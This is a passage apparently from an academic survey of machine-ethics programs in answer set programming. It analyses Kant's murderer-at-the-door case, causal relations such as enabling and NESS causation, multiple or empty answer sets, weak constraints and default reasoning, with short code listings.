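| lie | yes | no | no |
| refuse | yes | yes | yes |

The householder gives first priority to double effect, then to avoiding what a rule forbids, and last to doing what a rule or desire supports. Telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy double effect, so he compares them by the second principle and chooses to refuse.

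Refusal wins under any ranking of the three principles if lower principles break ties, because it satisfies all three and each of the other answers fails at least one. If the householder has to answer, as Kant stipulated, the truth wins under any ranking, because it satisfies double effect as well as every principle that the lie satisfies. Cointe and colleagues enter the double-effect verdicts in the table without deriving them, and they do not explain why the doctrine permits a true answer that leads to a murder but forbids a lie that prevents one.

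Their ASP program, which EthicAA offers for download, is about Robin Hood. In shortened notation, it chooses between acts as follows:

```
better_exists(P) ← prefers(Q, P), satisfies(B, Q).
rightful(A) ← satisfies(A, P), not better_exists(P).
```

An act is rightful if it satisfies a principle and no available act satisfies a principle that the agent ranks higher. Robin can give, steal, court Marian or wait. No act satisfies his first principle, which requires an act to be possible, desired and moral. Only giving to Paul, who is poor, satisfies the second, so that is what he should do. Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian all satisfy the third. If Robin ranked that principle above the second, all three would be rightful, since these rules do not use lower principles to break ties.

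Agents can also judge each other. Little John gives money to Peter, whom Robin believes to be rich, and Robin judges this unethical. When the programmer replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin judges the same gift ethical.

The ranking has a troubling result when the doctor puts the formula of humanity first and act utilitarianism second, with helpfulness as the value. The formula forbids every treatment, so it has no effect on the choice. The program moves on to act utilitarianism and selects Gamma, which takes organs from the patients it kills.

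To prevent this, the programmer could make the formula a constraint outside the ranking, which would rule out all three treatments. The programmer could also let the doctor treat nobody. The ranking would then select that option, as long as the program does not count leaving patients ill as an event that involves them.

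## Whether the truth-teller causes the murder or only enables it

Once the doctor gives a drug, some patients die without anyone making a further decision. But if Kant's householder tells the murderer where his friend is, the murderer still has to choose to kill. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) adds a causal model to its authors' framework that separates causing an event from enabling someone else's choice. The model also treats failures to act as events, so the solver can trace what follows from silence.

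### Four causal relations

How two events are related depends on whether the earlier one supplies or removes a precondition of the later one, and on whether the later one happens automatically or by decision.

| | Later event is automatic | Later event is a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier event supplies a precondition | causes | enables |
| Earlier event removes a precondition | prevents | excludes |

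In the paper's example, John causes the harm if he harms Sam himself. If he tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables Pat's action. Berreby and colleagues argue that people can be fully responsible for the automatic events they cause, but not fully causally responsible for what others choose to do. The law may still hold them responsible for those choices.

In shortened notation, the rules for causing and enabling are:

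```
causes(E, F)  ← occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), holds(F, T+1).
causes(F, U)  ← holds(F, T), prec(F, U), occurs(U, T), automatic(U).
enables(F, A) ← holds(F, T), prec(F, A), occurs(A, T), action(A).
```

causes(X, Z)  ← causes(X, Y), causes(Y, Z).
enables(X, Z) ← causes(X, Y), enables(Y, Z).
```

A chain of causes can end with an enabling link, but no rule extends the chain past that link, so John's remark never causes the harm to Sam. The 2015 trolley program also counted the preconditions of actions as causes, so it would have made the harm a consequence of the remark.

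Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are events. Berreby and colleagues take no side, but they need omissions in the program because people can be to blame for failing to act, for example when they don't rescue a drowning child. In the program, an omission occurs when someone could perform a particular action but does not. It doesn't change the state of the world, but its causal effects are the opposite of the action's. For example, failing to turn off a light causes the light to stay on.

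### Truth, lies and silence at the door

Berreby and colleagues do not discuss Kant's example, but their relations apply to it easily. Let `h` be the householder and `m` the murderer, who can attack only once he knows where the friend is:

```
prec(asked, act(h, truth)).       effect(act(h, truth), informed).
prec(asked, act(h, lie)).         effect(act(h, lie), misled).
prec(informed, act(m, attack)).   effect(act(m, attack), wounded).
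prec(wounded, death).             effect(death, neg(alive)).
```

Death is an automatic event here, and each man has one opportunity to act. The solver derives these relations:

| What happens | Relations |
|---|---|
| The householder tells the truth and the murderer attacks | the truth enables the attack; the attack causes the death |
| The householder tells the truth and the murderer holds back | the truth enables the decision to hold back; holding back prevents the death |
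| The householder lies | omitting the truth excludes the attack |
| The householder stays silent | omitting the truth excludes the attack |

In this encoding, the lie protects the friend only because it is not the truth, and silence protects him equally well. The householder can neither cause nor prevent the death, because the chain from the householder's answer to the death passes through the murderer's choice.

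When the murderer holds back, he deserves some credit, but the householder may still be to blame. Berreby and colleagues compare the householder to someone who knowingly offers an alcoholic a cocktail, and they say that person is culpable even if the alcoholic refuses it.

The result changes if the lie also sends the murderer away, and he has to be at the house to attack:

```
prec(at_house, act(m, attack)).   effect(act(h, lie), neg(at_house)).
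```

A householder who tells the truth now enables the attack in two ways, by informing the murderer and by not telling the lie that would have sent him away. This gives some support to Constant's side, because refusing to lie becomes a separate contribution to the murder.

But when the householder lies, the solver no longer derives that anything excludes the attack. An event excludes an action only if all the action's other preconditions hold. Here two preconditions fail, because the murderer is both uninformed and absent, so neither failure counts as excluding the attack. The program therefore identifies no one as responsible for the friend's safety, although either failure would be enough to prevent the attack. Berreby and colleagues leave cases with more causes than necessary for later work.

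### Three ways to encode the murderer's choice

In Ganascia's 2007 program, the programmer writes `consequence(truth(i), murder)`, which makes the murder a fixed result of the truthful answer. The program does not represent the murderer as choosing anything. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer states the causal relations by hand in Ganascia's 2015 version, and they make the same objection to the first trolley program.

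In the 2026 program for *The Wall*, the solver infers Ramon's killing as an automatic result of Pablo's answer. Icard and colleagues evaluate only Pablo's choices, so they treat everyone else's actions as reactions of the environment.

| Program | How the killing follows from the answer | Relation | Can the killer hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | the programmer lists it as a consequence | stipulated | no |
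| 2026 | as an automatic reaction | the answer causes the killing | no |
| 2018 | through a free choice | the answer enables the attack | yes |

The choice of encoding matters for any rule that mentions causing a death, such as this one:

```
impermissible(A) ← causes(A, death).
```

If the murderer reacts automatically, the rule forbids the truthful answer. A householder who also has a duty not to lie then has no permissible answer, much like Pablo. If the murderer acts freely, the rule permits the truthful answer, and the householder can obey both duties by answering honestly, as Kant held. The conflict returns if the rule also forbids enabling. Icard and colleagues call their maxim "do not enable killing", but every killing in their program is automatic, so the program cannot distinguish enabling from causing.

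A murderer who acts freely creates a problem for consequentialism, however. *Éthique et causalité* (Bourgne 2023) gives a rule for act utilitarianism that adds up the value of everything an act causes. If enabling does not count as causing, neither the truth nor the lie causes a death at the door. Both score zero, so the rule permits both. Few utilitarians would accept this, because the householder can foresee that the truth will probably lead to a murder.

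Legal philosophers disagree about whether people who enable a wrong also cause it. Berreby and colleagues cite Michael Moore, and H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, for the view that they do not, and John Gardner for the view that complicity in another person's wrong is a cause of it. One more rule encodes Gardner's view:

```
causes(E, U) ← enables(E, A), causes(A, U).
```

Under this rule, the truthful answer causes the death, so the murder counts under both the ban on causing death and the utilitarian sum. But the rule also applies to people with a much weaker connection to the crime. If the programmer lists having a knife as a precondition of the attack, the shopkeeper who sold the knife also causes the death.

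### How much difference the answer made

A program cannot distinguish the householder from the shopkeeper by the causal chain alone. Berreby and colleagues define four tests for a decision that is already causally related to some outcome. The solver compares what happened with alternatives that are identical up to the moment of the decision. Let W be the set of alternatives that contain the decision, V the set of those that do not, and O the set of alternatives in which the outcome occurs.

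- *Counterfactual dependence*: the outcome disappears if the person decides otherwise and everyone else acts as before, as far as they still can.
- *Cruciality*: the decision was the only route to the outcome, so V ∩ O = ∅.
- *Extrinsic necessity*: the outcome was unavoidable anyway, so V ⊆ O.
- *Elicited necessity*: the decision made the outcome unavoidable, so W ⊆ O.

An outcome can depend counterfactually on an action that is not crucial to it, as the paper's story about Paul illustrates. Paul gives first aid to an injured driver, takes him to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. If Paul does not call, the driver recovers only partly, but Paul can then help rehabilitate the driver's muscles, which would also lead to full recovery. The full recovery depends counterfactually on the call because the comparison without the call adds no new actions, such as rehabilitation.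 The call is not crucial, however, because rehabilitation could achieve the same result.

In the case of the murderer at the door, the results depend on what else could have happened. The table applies the tests to the truthful answer and the death. It also adds Gardner's rule so that the answer counts as a cause even when the murderer is free.

| Situation | Death depends on the answer | Only route | Unavoidable anyway | Answer made it unavoidable |
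|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free murderer; only the householder can tell him | yes | yes | no | no |
| Free murderer; a neighbour could have told him but did not | yes | no | no | no |
| Automatic attack; only the householder can tell him | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Automatic attack; the murderer would have found the friend anyway | no | no | yes | yes |

Berreby and colleagues expect a "yes" to increase responsibility in every column except "unavoidable anyway", where a "yes" tends to reduce it. They do not turn the answers into a score, and they doubt that inevitability always excuses the agent. For example, a gang member who commits a murder on orders should not escape blame just because another member would otherwise have done it.

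They do show how the tests can express an existing definition. Emiliano Lorini and colleagues hold a person actively responsible for an outcome if that person ensures it and it was not inevitable. In terms of the tests, the decision must make the outcome unavoidable, and the outcome must have been avoidable otherwise. Only the third row meets this definition. A truthful householder is therefore actively responsible for the death if the programmer makes the attack automatic, but not if the murderer can hold back.

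The printed code departs from the definitions when the outcome is a decision, because it counts an action as having arisen whether the person performs or omits it. If the outcome is the attack instead of the death, the solver therefore derives that the truth makes the attack unavoidable. But the murderer can still hold back, so the truth only makes the choice of whether to attack unavoidable.

### When several people act at once

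The tests also rely on there being only one decision at a time. At the door, the householder could either tell the truth or lie, and by staying silent he omits both. To test the silence, the printed code performs every action omitted at that moment, so in the alternative scenario the householder tells the truth and lies at once.

*ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) presents a framework in which several agents can act at once, which, according to the paper, lets programmers model omissions precisely. ACE stands for action, causality and ethics, the framework's three layers. The ethics layer combines the earlier models of the good and the right.

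Simultaneous actions make it harder to identify causes. Bourgne gives the example of three factories that each pour 60 litres of waste into a river, which becomes toxic above 100 litres. If any one factory had poured nothing, the river would still have received 120 litres. Under a test that counts a factory as a cause only if the harm would not have occurred without it, none of the three is a cause.

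In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Camilo Sarmiento and colleagues avoid this problem in the causal layer by formalizing the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. Any two of the three factories form such a set, so all three are causes.

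To find the causes of a condition, their method works backwards:

1. Find a smallest set of facts that makes the condition true.
2. For each fact, find the events that made it true, provided that it was false before and has stayed true since.
3. If one of those events was automatic, find the causes of whatever triggered it.
4. Stop at an action, because an agent chose it.

Their own example has two factories upstream of a village. One makes loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines, and the plant that normally treats the medicine factory's waste has broken down. Either factory's waste alone would pollute the lake enough to make the village's waterworks fail. If both factories start production at time 0, they discharge waste at time 1, the waterworks fail at time 2, and the village has no water at time 3. Working backwards, the program identifies both factories and the broken treatment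 plant as causes.

If the loudspeaker factory starts first, only that factory counts as a cause. The medicine factory also discharges waste, but the lake is already too polluted to treat, so this discharge makes no new fact true and the chain ends there.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their ASP translation is sound and complete, meaning that the solver derives that an event is a cause exactly when it meets the definition. The result holds for any condition written as a list of alternatives, provided that no alternative is redundant and the condition is neither always true nor always false. They prove this for direct causes, causes further back in the chain, and the causes of automatic events. The programs discussed so far came with no such proof, and several contain misprints that change the verdict. The theorems do not show that the NESS test is the right account of causation, which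 remains a philosophical question.

The NESS definition improves on the 2018 model when two people inform the murderer. Suppose the householder tells him where the friend is, and a neighbour repeats it a moment later. In the 2018 model, the neighbour also enables the attack, because the rule for causing a fact does not check whether the fact was already true. Under the NESS definition, the neighbour causes nothing, because the murderer already knew. If the two speak at the same moment, both cause him to know.

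But the NESS definition has no enabling relation, and its chains stop at free actions. If the murderer chooses to attack, the solver finds no relation between the householder's answer and the death. In 2023 Bourgne still listed omissions, preventing, enabling and excluding as future work for this definition. The other model can represent enabling but has trouble with redundant causes, which the NESS definition handles.

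*Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) uses the NESS definition in a formal model of argument. Work on related definitions of causation has continued in the situation calculus, another logic of action, with *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) and *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026).

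### Whether the liar answers for accidents

The causal relations also make it possible to test Kant's claim that liars, unlike truth-tellers, are responsible for the accidental consequences of what they say. In his example, the lie accidentally sends the murderer to the friend in the street.

To encode this, the programmer makes the lie put the murderer in the street, where he can attack if the friend is there too. The two deaths then have matching causal traces:

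| | Householder's answer | Murderer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Friend at home, honest answer | the truth enables the attack | the attack causes the death |
| Friend in the street, lie | the lie enables the attack | the attack causes the death |

The truth-teller and the liar both enable a murder, so enabling makes either both of them responsible or neither. The friend also enables the attack in the street by slipping out, but nobody would hold him responsible for his own murder.

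The four tests do not distinguish between the two householders either. Their results depend on whether the murderer had other ways to find the friend and whether he could have held back, not on whether the answer was honest. Considering what each householder foresees would favour the liar, who expects his friend to be safe, while the truth-teller can expect a murder. Berreby and colleagues leave intention and uncertainty for later work, so their program cannot take foresight into account.

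Kant's own reason is that the truthful householder was not free to say anything else. Encoding this literally, by making the truthful answer an automatic event triggered by the question, would confuse a duty with an inability. The householder is able to lie, and the dispute is about whether he is permitted to. The tests apply only to decisions, so under this encoding they would apply to the lie but not to the truthful answer.

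Richard Wright's account of legal liability shows more clearly where Kant's asymmetry comes from. As Sarmiento and colleagues describe it, a court first identifies conduct that could make someone liable, such as negligence, then determines whether that conduct contributed to the harm, and finally considers whether other causes reduce or remove the liability. Only the second step is purely factual, and it is the one their program performs. Kant distinguishes the two householders at the first step, because he regards lying as wrongful and truthfulness as a duty. He also doesn't reduce or remove the liar's liability at the third step, although a court might consider the murderer's free choice and the chance meeting as other causes.

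The asymmetry therefore needs a moral rule of its own. The rule suggested earlier for Pablo made liars answerable whenever a killing occurred, even if the lie had nothing to do with it. The causal relations can correct this. With Gardner's rule in the program, one further rule is enough:

```
answerable(D, U) ← dishonest(D, X), causes(act(D, X), U).
```

A liar is now responsible for a death only if the lie contributed to it, whether the killer acts freely or automatically. Deleting the condition `dishonest(D, X)` would make the truth-teller responsible too.

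## What several answer sets, or none, say about a dilemma

A solver may return one answer set for a dilemma, several, or none. Across the programs for the murderer, the trolley and *The Wall*, getting several answer sets has four different meanings, so an agent can't assume that each set is an acceptable answer. It has to know which meaning applies before it can act on the output.

### Four meanings of a second answer set

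Ganascia's Aristotelian program produces an *unresolved tie*, with the truth in half of the answer sets and the lie in the other half. The split comes from `just(truth) ← not unjust(truth)` and the matching rule for `unjust`. The tie means that the programmer has not ranked lying against murder, and adding that preference removes it.

In the trolley program, the agent first chooses between the push and the switch, and the constraint `← occurs(A, T), impermissible(A, T)` then removes the forbidden choices. Berreby and colleagues expect this to leave "no, one or a number of stable models", each representing a permissible action. If two remain, the dilemma is still resolved, because the agent may do either.

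In Icard and colleagues' program for *The Wall*, each answer set represents one thing Pablo could do. It also contains the verdict on that act, derived by rules such as `permissible ← not impermissible`. The number of answer sets is therefore the number of options Pablo has, whether or not they are permissible.

In the programs by Wright, the answer sets contain *conflicting duties honoured one at a time*. The shortest version of the case about the minor who kills is:

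```
p ← k, not ¬p.
¬p ← m, not p.
```

If a killer is a minor, the answer sets are {k, m, p} and {k, m, ¬p}. Each follows one law but not the other. Wright accepts this result but adds named exceptions, so that each answer set also shows which law is overridden.

The tie and the legal conflict have the same logical form, a pair of rules that each apply only if the other does not, so the output doesn't distinguish them. The reader has to know what the rules were meant to represent, because a ranking of values would settle the tie, while a court's decision would settle the legal conflict.

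### Credulous and sceptical conclusions

A conclusion is sceptical, or cautious, if it belongs to every answer set (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, *Proceedings of the 39th International Conference on Logic Programming*, 2023). Provetti's `drinks` was an example. A conclusion is credulous if it belongs to at least one answer set. Wright uses "credulous" slightly differently, to mean choosing exactly one answer set and accepting everything in it. Committing to one set prevents an agent from combining conclusions that never occur together, such as a duty to punish and a duty not to.

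The table applies both kinds of reasoning to the murderer's question. The second and third rows assume a simple ban on lying and a householder who may stay silent.

| Meaning | Answer sets | In every answer set | In some but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| tie (2007 program, no preference) | truth; lie | the householder answers | truth, lie |
| menu | truth; silence | no particular act | truth, silence |
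| decisions to be judged | truth, permissible; lie, impermissible; silence, permissible | no particular act | all three acts and both verdicts |
| conflicting duties (Wright's rules, no oath) | lying obligatory and permitted; lying only permitted | lying is permitted | lying is obligatory |

When two answers tie, a sceptical householder knows that he must answer but not which answer to give. A credulous one can pick either, and may send the murderer to his friend because the programmer left out a preference. The sensible response is to ask for the missing ranking before acting.

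Credulous reasoning is suitable when the answer sets represent alternative permitted options, because an act is permitted if it occurs in any of them. An act that occurs in every answer set is the only permitted option, so the agent must do it. For example, if the householder in the second row cannot stay silent, telling the truth is the only permitted option.

Neither kind of reasoning works on the list of decisions if the agent looks only for acts. A credulous agent would conclude that it can lie, although the answer set with the lie also contains `impermissible`. The agent should look for one that contains both the act and `permissible`.

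In the last row, sceptical reasoning answers one of Kant's two questions, whether the householder may lie, but not whether he must. For a witness under oath it answers neither. Wright considers this unacceptable in a court, because on Kant's view any enforcement without a definite ruling is wrongful coercion. A ruling can also settle further questions. If punishment always means prison, a court that decides to punish the minor must imprison her, whereas a sceptical court could conclude nothing about prison.

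### When there is no answer set

Sceptical reasoning is useless when there are no answer sets, since every statement then trivially belongs to all of them. The householder would have to both tell the truth and lie. An agent must check that an answer set exists before reasoning sceptically, and if none does, find out why.

In this program, every option is wrong:

```
asked.   murderer.
1 {truth, lie} 1 ← asked.
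wrong(lie) ← lie.
wrong(truth) ← truth, murderer.
← wrong(A).
```

The last line removes both answers, so there is no answer set. A spelling mistake can have the same effect. Suppose the programmer drops the rules about wrongness and derives `answered` from either answer, but misspells the constraint as `← not answer`. No rule derives `answer`, so the constraint removes both answers.

Deleting the moral constraint distinguishes the two programs. Without `← wrong(A)`, the first has two answer sets, one with `truth` and `wrong(truth)` and the other with `lie` and `wrong(lie)`. Both options therefore exist, and the moral rules rule them out. The misspelled program contains no moral constraint to delete, so the error must be in its description of the situation.

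This test does not find mistakes in the moral rules. The Kantian program as Ganascia printed it rejects the maxim of truth because one line is reversed. If a programmer also bans the maxim of lying directly, the program has no answer set. Deleting `← not ideal_world` restores an answer set in which everyone is trusted but there is no ideal world. The mistake is visible in this answer set because Ganascia defines an ideal world by trust.

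The list of options may be incomplete, as in the trolley program with the numbers reversed, where the agent cannot choose to do nothing. An empty result can also mean that several options are fine, as when Ganascia's 2007 program derives two equally harmless answers but allows only one.

Programmers can avoid much of this ambiguity by deriving verdicts instead of deleting options. If Pablo cannot stay silent, Icard and colleagues' version of deontologism makes each of his remaining decisions impermissible. The solver still returns every decision, along with the maxim it violates, and `impermissible` becomes a sceptical conclusion, so programmers can distinguish a genuine dilemma from a crash.

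### Whether a broken duty leaves something owed

Philosophers disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist. Kant thought that opposite duties could not both bind someone, though he allowed that the grounds for them could compete, with the stronger ground prevailing. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that conflicts between obligations are more like conflicts between desires than between beliefs. Someone who acts on one of two conflicting obligations may reasonably regret not meeting the other, whereas people give up a belief when they discover it is false.

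Williams kept the principle that people ought to do only what they can do, but gave up the principle that someone who ought to do *a* and ought to do *b* ought to do both. The second principle is one of the axioms that cause trouble in standard deontic logic. Wright's answer sets are similar in that each of the conflicting duties holds in some answer set, but no answer set combines them. However, Wright wants a court to remove the conflict, whereas Williams thought part of it could remain after the decision.

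Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), added that a dilemma does not make a moral code inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. The program above is consistent in this sense, because deleting the fact `murderer` leaves an answer set in which the householder tells the truth and does nothing wrong. If no set of facts produced such an answer set, the rules would be inconsistent.

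A moral remainder is what is left of the duty the agent did not follow. It may be regret, or a further duty to apologize or make amends. W. D. Ross held that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress should still make it up to the person they made the promise to.

Whether an answer set can record this depends on the encoding. The constraint `← lie` leaves no answer set with a lie, so there is nowhere to record a remainder. The default `truth ← asked, not exception` allows the lie but cancels the duty, so nothing is owed. Separating the duty from its fulfilment preserves it:

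```
duty(truth) ← asked.
owed(truth) ← duty(truth), lie.
```

If the householder lies, the answer set now contains `owed(truth)`, even if other rules make the lie permissible. In Icard and colleagues' principialism, the answer set still lists honesty as a violated principle when an exception excuses Pablo's lie. A rule for `owed(truth)` could use that fact, but no rule in their program derives a further duty from it.

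The programmer must also decide who is owed something. Constant would say that the murderer is owed nothing, because he had no right to the truth. Kant thought a lie wronged mankind in general, so no particular person is owed an apology. The case for a remainder may be stronger when the householder tells the truth, because he then owes something to the friend whose hiding place he revealed.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) also illustrate the difference between an exception and an excusable violation in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, presented at the same 2023 conference. In their example, holiday cottages must not have fences, except that a cottage by the sea may have one. If there is a fence, it must be white. The duty to make the fence white is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only when someone violates another duty. They describe it as "the least thing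 to do to set things right".

An inland fence breaks the rule and so must be white, while a seaside fence falls under the exception and can be any colour. Hatschka and colleagues tested the seaside case and got two answer sets, neither of which required a white fence. On Constant's view, lying to a murderer is like the seaside fence, but on a view like Ross's it is like the inland one, because the householder has overridden a duty and may have to make amends.

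*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) resolves the contrary-to-duty paradox by treating obligations, prohibitions and permissions as constraints that the program enforces only under certain conditions.

### Choosing the least bad violation

Hatschka and colleagues mainly use weak constraints, written `:~`. An ordinary constraint removes any answer set that violates it, whereas a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver keeps the answer sets with the smallest total weight of violated constraints at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties.

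Suppose the householder is hiding two friends and must answer:

```
asked.   friend(anna).   friend(ben).
1 {truth, lie} 1 ← asked.
betrayed(F) ← truth, friend(F).
:~ lie. [3:1]
:~ betrayed(F). [2:1]
```

Lying has a weight of 3 and each betrayal a weight of 2, all at level 1. The last line adds its penalty once per friend. The result depends on the number of friends and on the levels:

| Case | Penalty for the lie | Penalty for the truth | Result |
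|---|---|---|---|
| one friend, same level | 3 | 2 | truth |
| two friends, same level | 3 | 4 | lie |
| two friends, lying moved to level 2 | 3 at level 2 | 4 at level 1 | truth |

In the last row, a hundred friends would make no difference, because no number of penalties at level 1 can outweigh one at level 2. This gives Kant's verdict but does not ban lying absolutely. If lying were the householder's only option, the solver would return the lie with its penalty, whereas the constraint `← lie` would leave no answer set.

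Hatschka and colleagues apply the method to Plato's dilemma, in which someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to help her child in an emergency. Helping the child is at level 3 and meeting the friend at level 2, and an ordinary constraint prevents her from doing both. The program has one optimal answer set, which contains the obligation to help.

The dinner obligation is missing from that answer set because the encoding allows an answer set to contain an obligation only if the agent fulfils it. The broken promise appears only as a penalty of 1 at level 2. This penalty is a remainder of sorts, but it does not identify the friend or what the agent should do for her. The programmer would need a separate contrary-to-duty rule requiring an apology.

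Weak constraints do not rule out ties either. In one of their examples, three compatible duties together matter as much as a fourth that conflicts with them. If each of the three has weight *k* and the fourth has weight 3*k*, both choices have a penalty of 3*k* and the solver returns both.

They also tested the method on a version of Pac-man that forbids eating ghosts. Sometimes two ghosts trap Pac-man and he has to eat one, so a strict ban would leave him with no legal move. In 1,000 games, he ate an average of 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 under an earlier program based on defeasible deontic logic. In another version, protecting the blue ghost had a higher priority level than protecting the orange one, and the ban on eating the orange ghost ended once he had eaten any ghost. In that version, he ate an average of 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ones per game.

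A drawback of this method is that it makes every obligation comparable with every other. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that some systems of norms may need solutions that nobody can rank. Someone who thinks that honesty and loyalty have no common measure would reject the weights 3 and 2, and would also reject equal weights, which would mean that the two matter equally. Icard and colleagues compare total utilities without weak constraints, which keeps every decision available for evaluation under the other theories. Optimizing for one theory would discard the decisions that rank lower under it.

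### Permission by default when duties conflict

Many of these programs treat an act as permitted if they cannot derive a prohibition against it. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) proves that such weak permissions are not sceptical conclusions when they depend on an unresolved conflict between duties.

His example is the *Sea Watch 3*, a ship that was rescuing migrants in the Mediterranean in 2019. Maritime law requires a nearby ship to assist a vessel in distress, but an Italian decree banned this ship from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy. Under a further rule, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear. In the form Governatori uses for his proof, with the duty to alert omitted, the rules are:

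```
obl(assist)  ← not obl(¬assist).
obl(¬assist) ← not obl(assist).
weak(assist)  ← not obl(¬assist).
weak(¬assist) ← not obl(assist).
obl(keep_clear) ← weak(¬assist).
```

There are two answer sets:

- {obl(assist), weak(assist)}
- {obl(¬assist), weak(¬assist), obl(keep_clear)}

The obligation to assist is not in both answer sets, so a sceptical reasoner cannot derive it. If weak permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, the ship should then be permitted not to assist, but `weak(¬assist)` is not in both answer sets either. This happens because `not` is evaluated within one answer set at a time, while a sceptical conclusion must hold in all of them. The well-founded semantics, which can leave statements undefined, derives neither permission, and Governatori proves a parallel result for formal argumentation.

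This is a problem for only one of the two approaches to unresolved conflicts that Governatori describes, the one that treats the failure to establish a duty as a permission. Some legal applications may need that approach. The other approach draws no conclusion, so the ship has no duty to keep clear, and sceptical reasoning gives this result.

A programmer could implement the second approach by running the solver twice, first to find the sceptical obligations and then to permit whatever they do not forbid. The ship would be permitted to assist or not, but it would also have to keep clear, so it could not act on the permission to assist. An Italian tribunal later held that maritime law prevailed in this case, which removes the conflict.

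The result affects only some of the "permitted unless forbidden" rules in the ethical programs:

| Program | Rule | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian, 2007 | `act(A) ← answers(A), not unjust(A)` | yes, when there is a tie |
| Constant, 2007 | `principle(truth(i, Q)) ← not undeserving(Q)` | no |
| trolley, 2015 | `← occurs(A, T), impermissible(A, T)` | no |
| perjury (Wright) | `q1 ← act, not ob(truth)` | yes, for a sceptical reader |
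| *The Wall*, 2026 | `permissible ← not impermissible` | no |

In the Aristotelian program, `just` and `unjust` block each other, as the ship's two duties do. A sceptical reader cannot conclude that telling the truth is unjust or that the householder may tell it. Wright's `q1` is in effect a weak permission to lie, since it holds whenever the solver does not derive the duty of truthfulness. Wright avoids the problem by having someone choose one answer set, in which either the duty or its exception holds.

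The other three programs derive their prohibitions without such a loop. Pablo's two maxims can conflict, but neither blocks the other, so the solver derives every prohibition that applies.

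## What defeasible rules add and what they cost

The encodings use negation as failure mainly to add exceptions without rewriting a rule, to make facts persist until an event changes them, and to permit any act that no rule forbids. All three uses save the programmer a lot of writing, but they also let a missing fact change a moral verdict without warning.

### One honesty rule and two exceptions

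Suppose the programmer of the earlier honesty rule, which already has an exception for murderers, decides that bluffing in a card game is also acceptable, and adds a third line:

```
truth ← asked, not exception.
exception ← murderer.
exception ← game.
```

The first two lines stay as they were. In classical logic, adding an exception to `asked → truth` has no effect, because the rule still implies `truth` whenever someone asks. The programmer has to replace the rule each time:

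```
asked → truth
asked ∧ ¬murderer → truth
asked ∧ ¬murderer ∧ ¬game → truth
```

The classical rule also needs more facts about each case.

| Facts supplied | Default program | Last classical rule |
|---|---|---|
| asked | truth | no conclusion |
| asked, ¬murderer | truth | no conclusion |
| asked, ¬murderer, ¬game | truth | truth |
| asked, murderer | exception, so no duty | no conclusion |

The classical rule gave `truth` in the second row before the programmer added the exception for games. Now every case description must also state that nobody is playing a game.

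### Persistence and permission

Persistence saves even more writing. In a story with 10 kinds of event and 20 fluents, where each kind of event changes two fluents, the programmer lists 20 effects and the law of inertia covers the other 180 combinations of event and fluent. Without that default, the programmer would need 180 more statements, such as that asking a question kills nobody. Representing everything that an event leaves unchanged is called the frame problem. According to *Defeasible Reasoning*, attempts to solve it led AI researchers to nonmonotonic logic in the early 1980s, although they did not know that philosophers had been studying such reasoning since at least the 1950s.

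Permission works in a similar way. With the rule `permissible(A) ← option(A), not impermissible(A)`, the programmer writes only the prohibitions, and the solver concludes that eating breakfast is permissible because no rule forbids it. A classical prover cannot draw that conclusion from a list of prohibitions unless the programmer also states that the list is complete.

### Rewriting the programs without defaults

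A programmer who can list every exception can get the same verdicts from classical logic. The standard method, completion, replaces all the rules for a conclusion with a single statement that the conclusion holds exactly when one of them applies. If someone asks a question and there is no murderer or game, the completed program is:

```
truth ↔ asked ∧ ¬exception
exception ↔ murderer ∨ game
asked.   ¬murderer.   ¬game.
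```

These statements imply `truth`. One equivalence likewise replaces the 180 statements about what stays the same:

```
holds(F, T+1) ↔ (some event at T initiates F)
                ∨ (holds(F, T) ∧ ¬clipped(F, T))
```

Completion also preserves ties. The rules for `happy` and `sad` become `happy ↔ ¬sad`, which is true in two situations, just as the original program has two answer sets. The rule `p ← not p` becomes `p ↔ ¬p`, which is never true.

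For a finite list of people, acts and times, defaults mainly make a program easier to revise. If someone turns out to be a murderer, the ASP programmer only has to add the fact `murderer`, while the classical programmer must also delete `¬murderer` to avoid a contradiction.

Berreby and colleagues say that logic programming tools other than ASP could have handled their 2015 trolley program, though they expected later extensions, especially for ethical plans, to make full use of ASP. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) point out in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that an ASP program without constraints or cycles through negation coincides with a program in Prolog, an older logic programming language. Prolog also has negation as failure, so the trolley program's rules for persistence and permission would still be defaults if it were written in Prolog.

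Completion alone is also not enough for the trolley program's causal chains, because of this rule:

```
consequence(X, Z) ← consequence(X, Y), consequence(Y, Z).
```

Throwing the switch counts as a consequence of itself. If X and Y both stand for throwing the switch, and Z stands for the crash with the five workers, the rule lets the statement that throwing the switch leads to the crash support itself. The completed program therefore allows a situation in which this statement is true although the train never reaches the workers. An answer set cannot contain a statement supported only by itself, because support must ultimately come from facts. A programmer using classical logic could exclude such statements by numbering the links in each chain, so that a long chain has to be built from shorter ones.

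### Kantian ethics in a classical theorem prover

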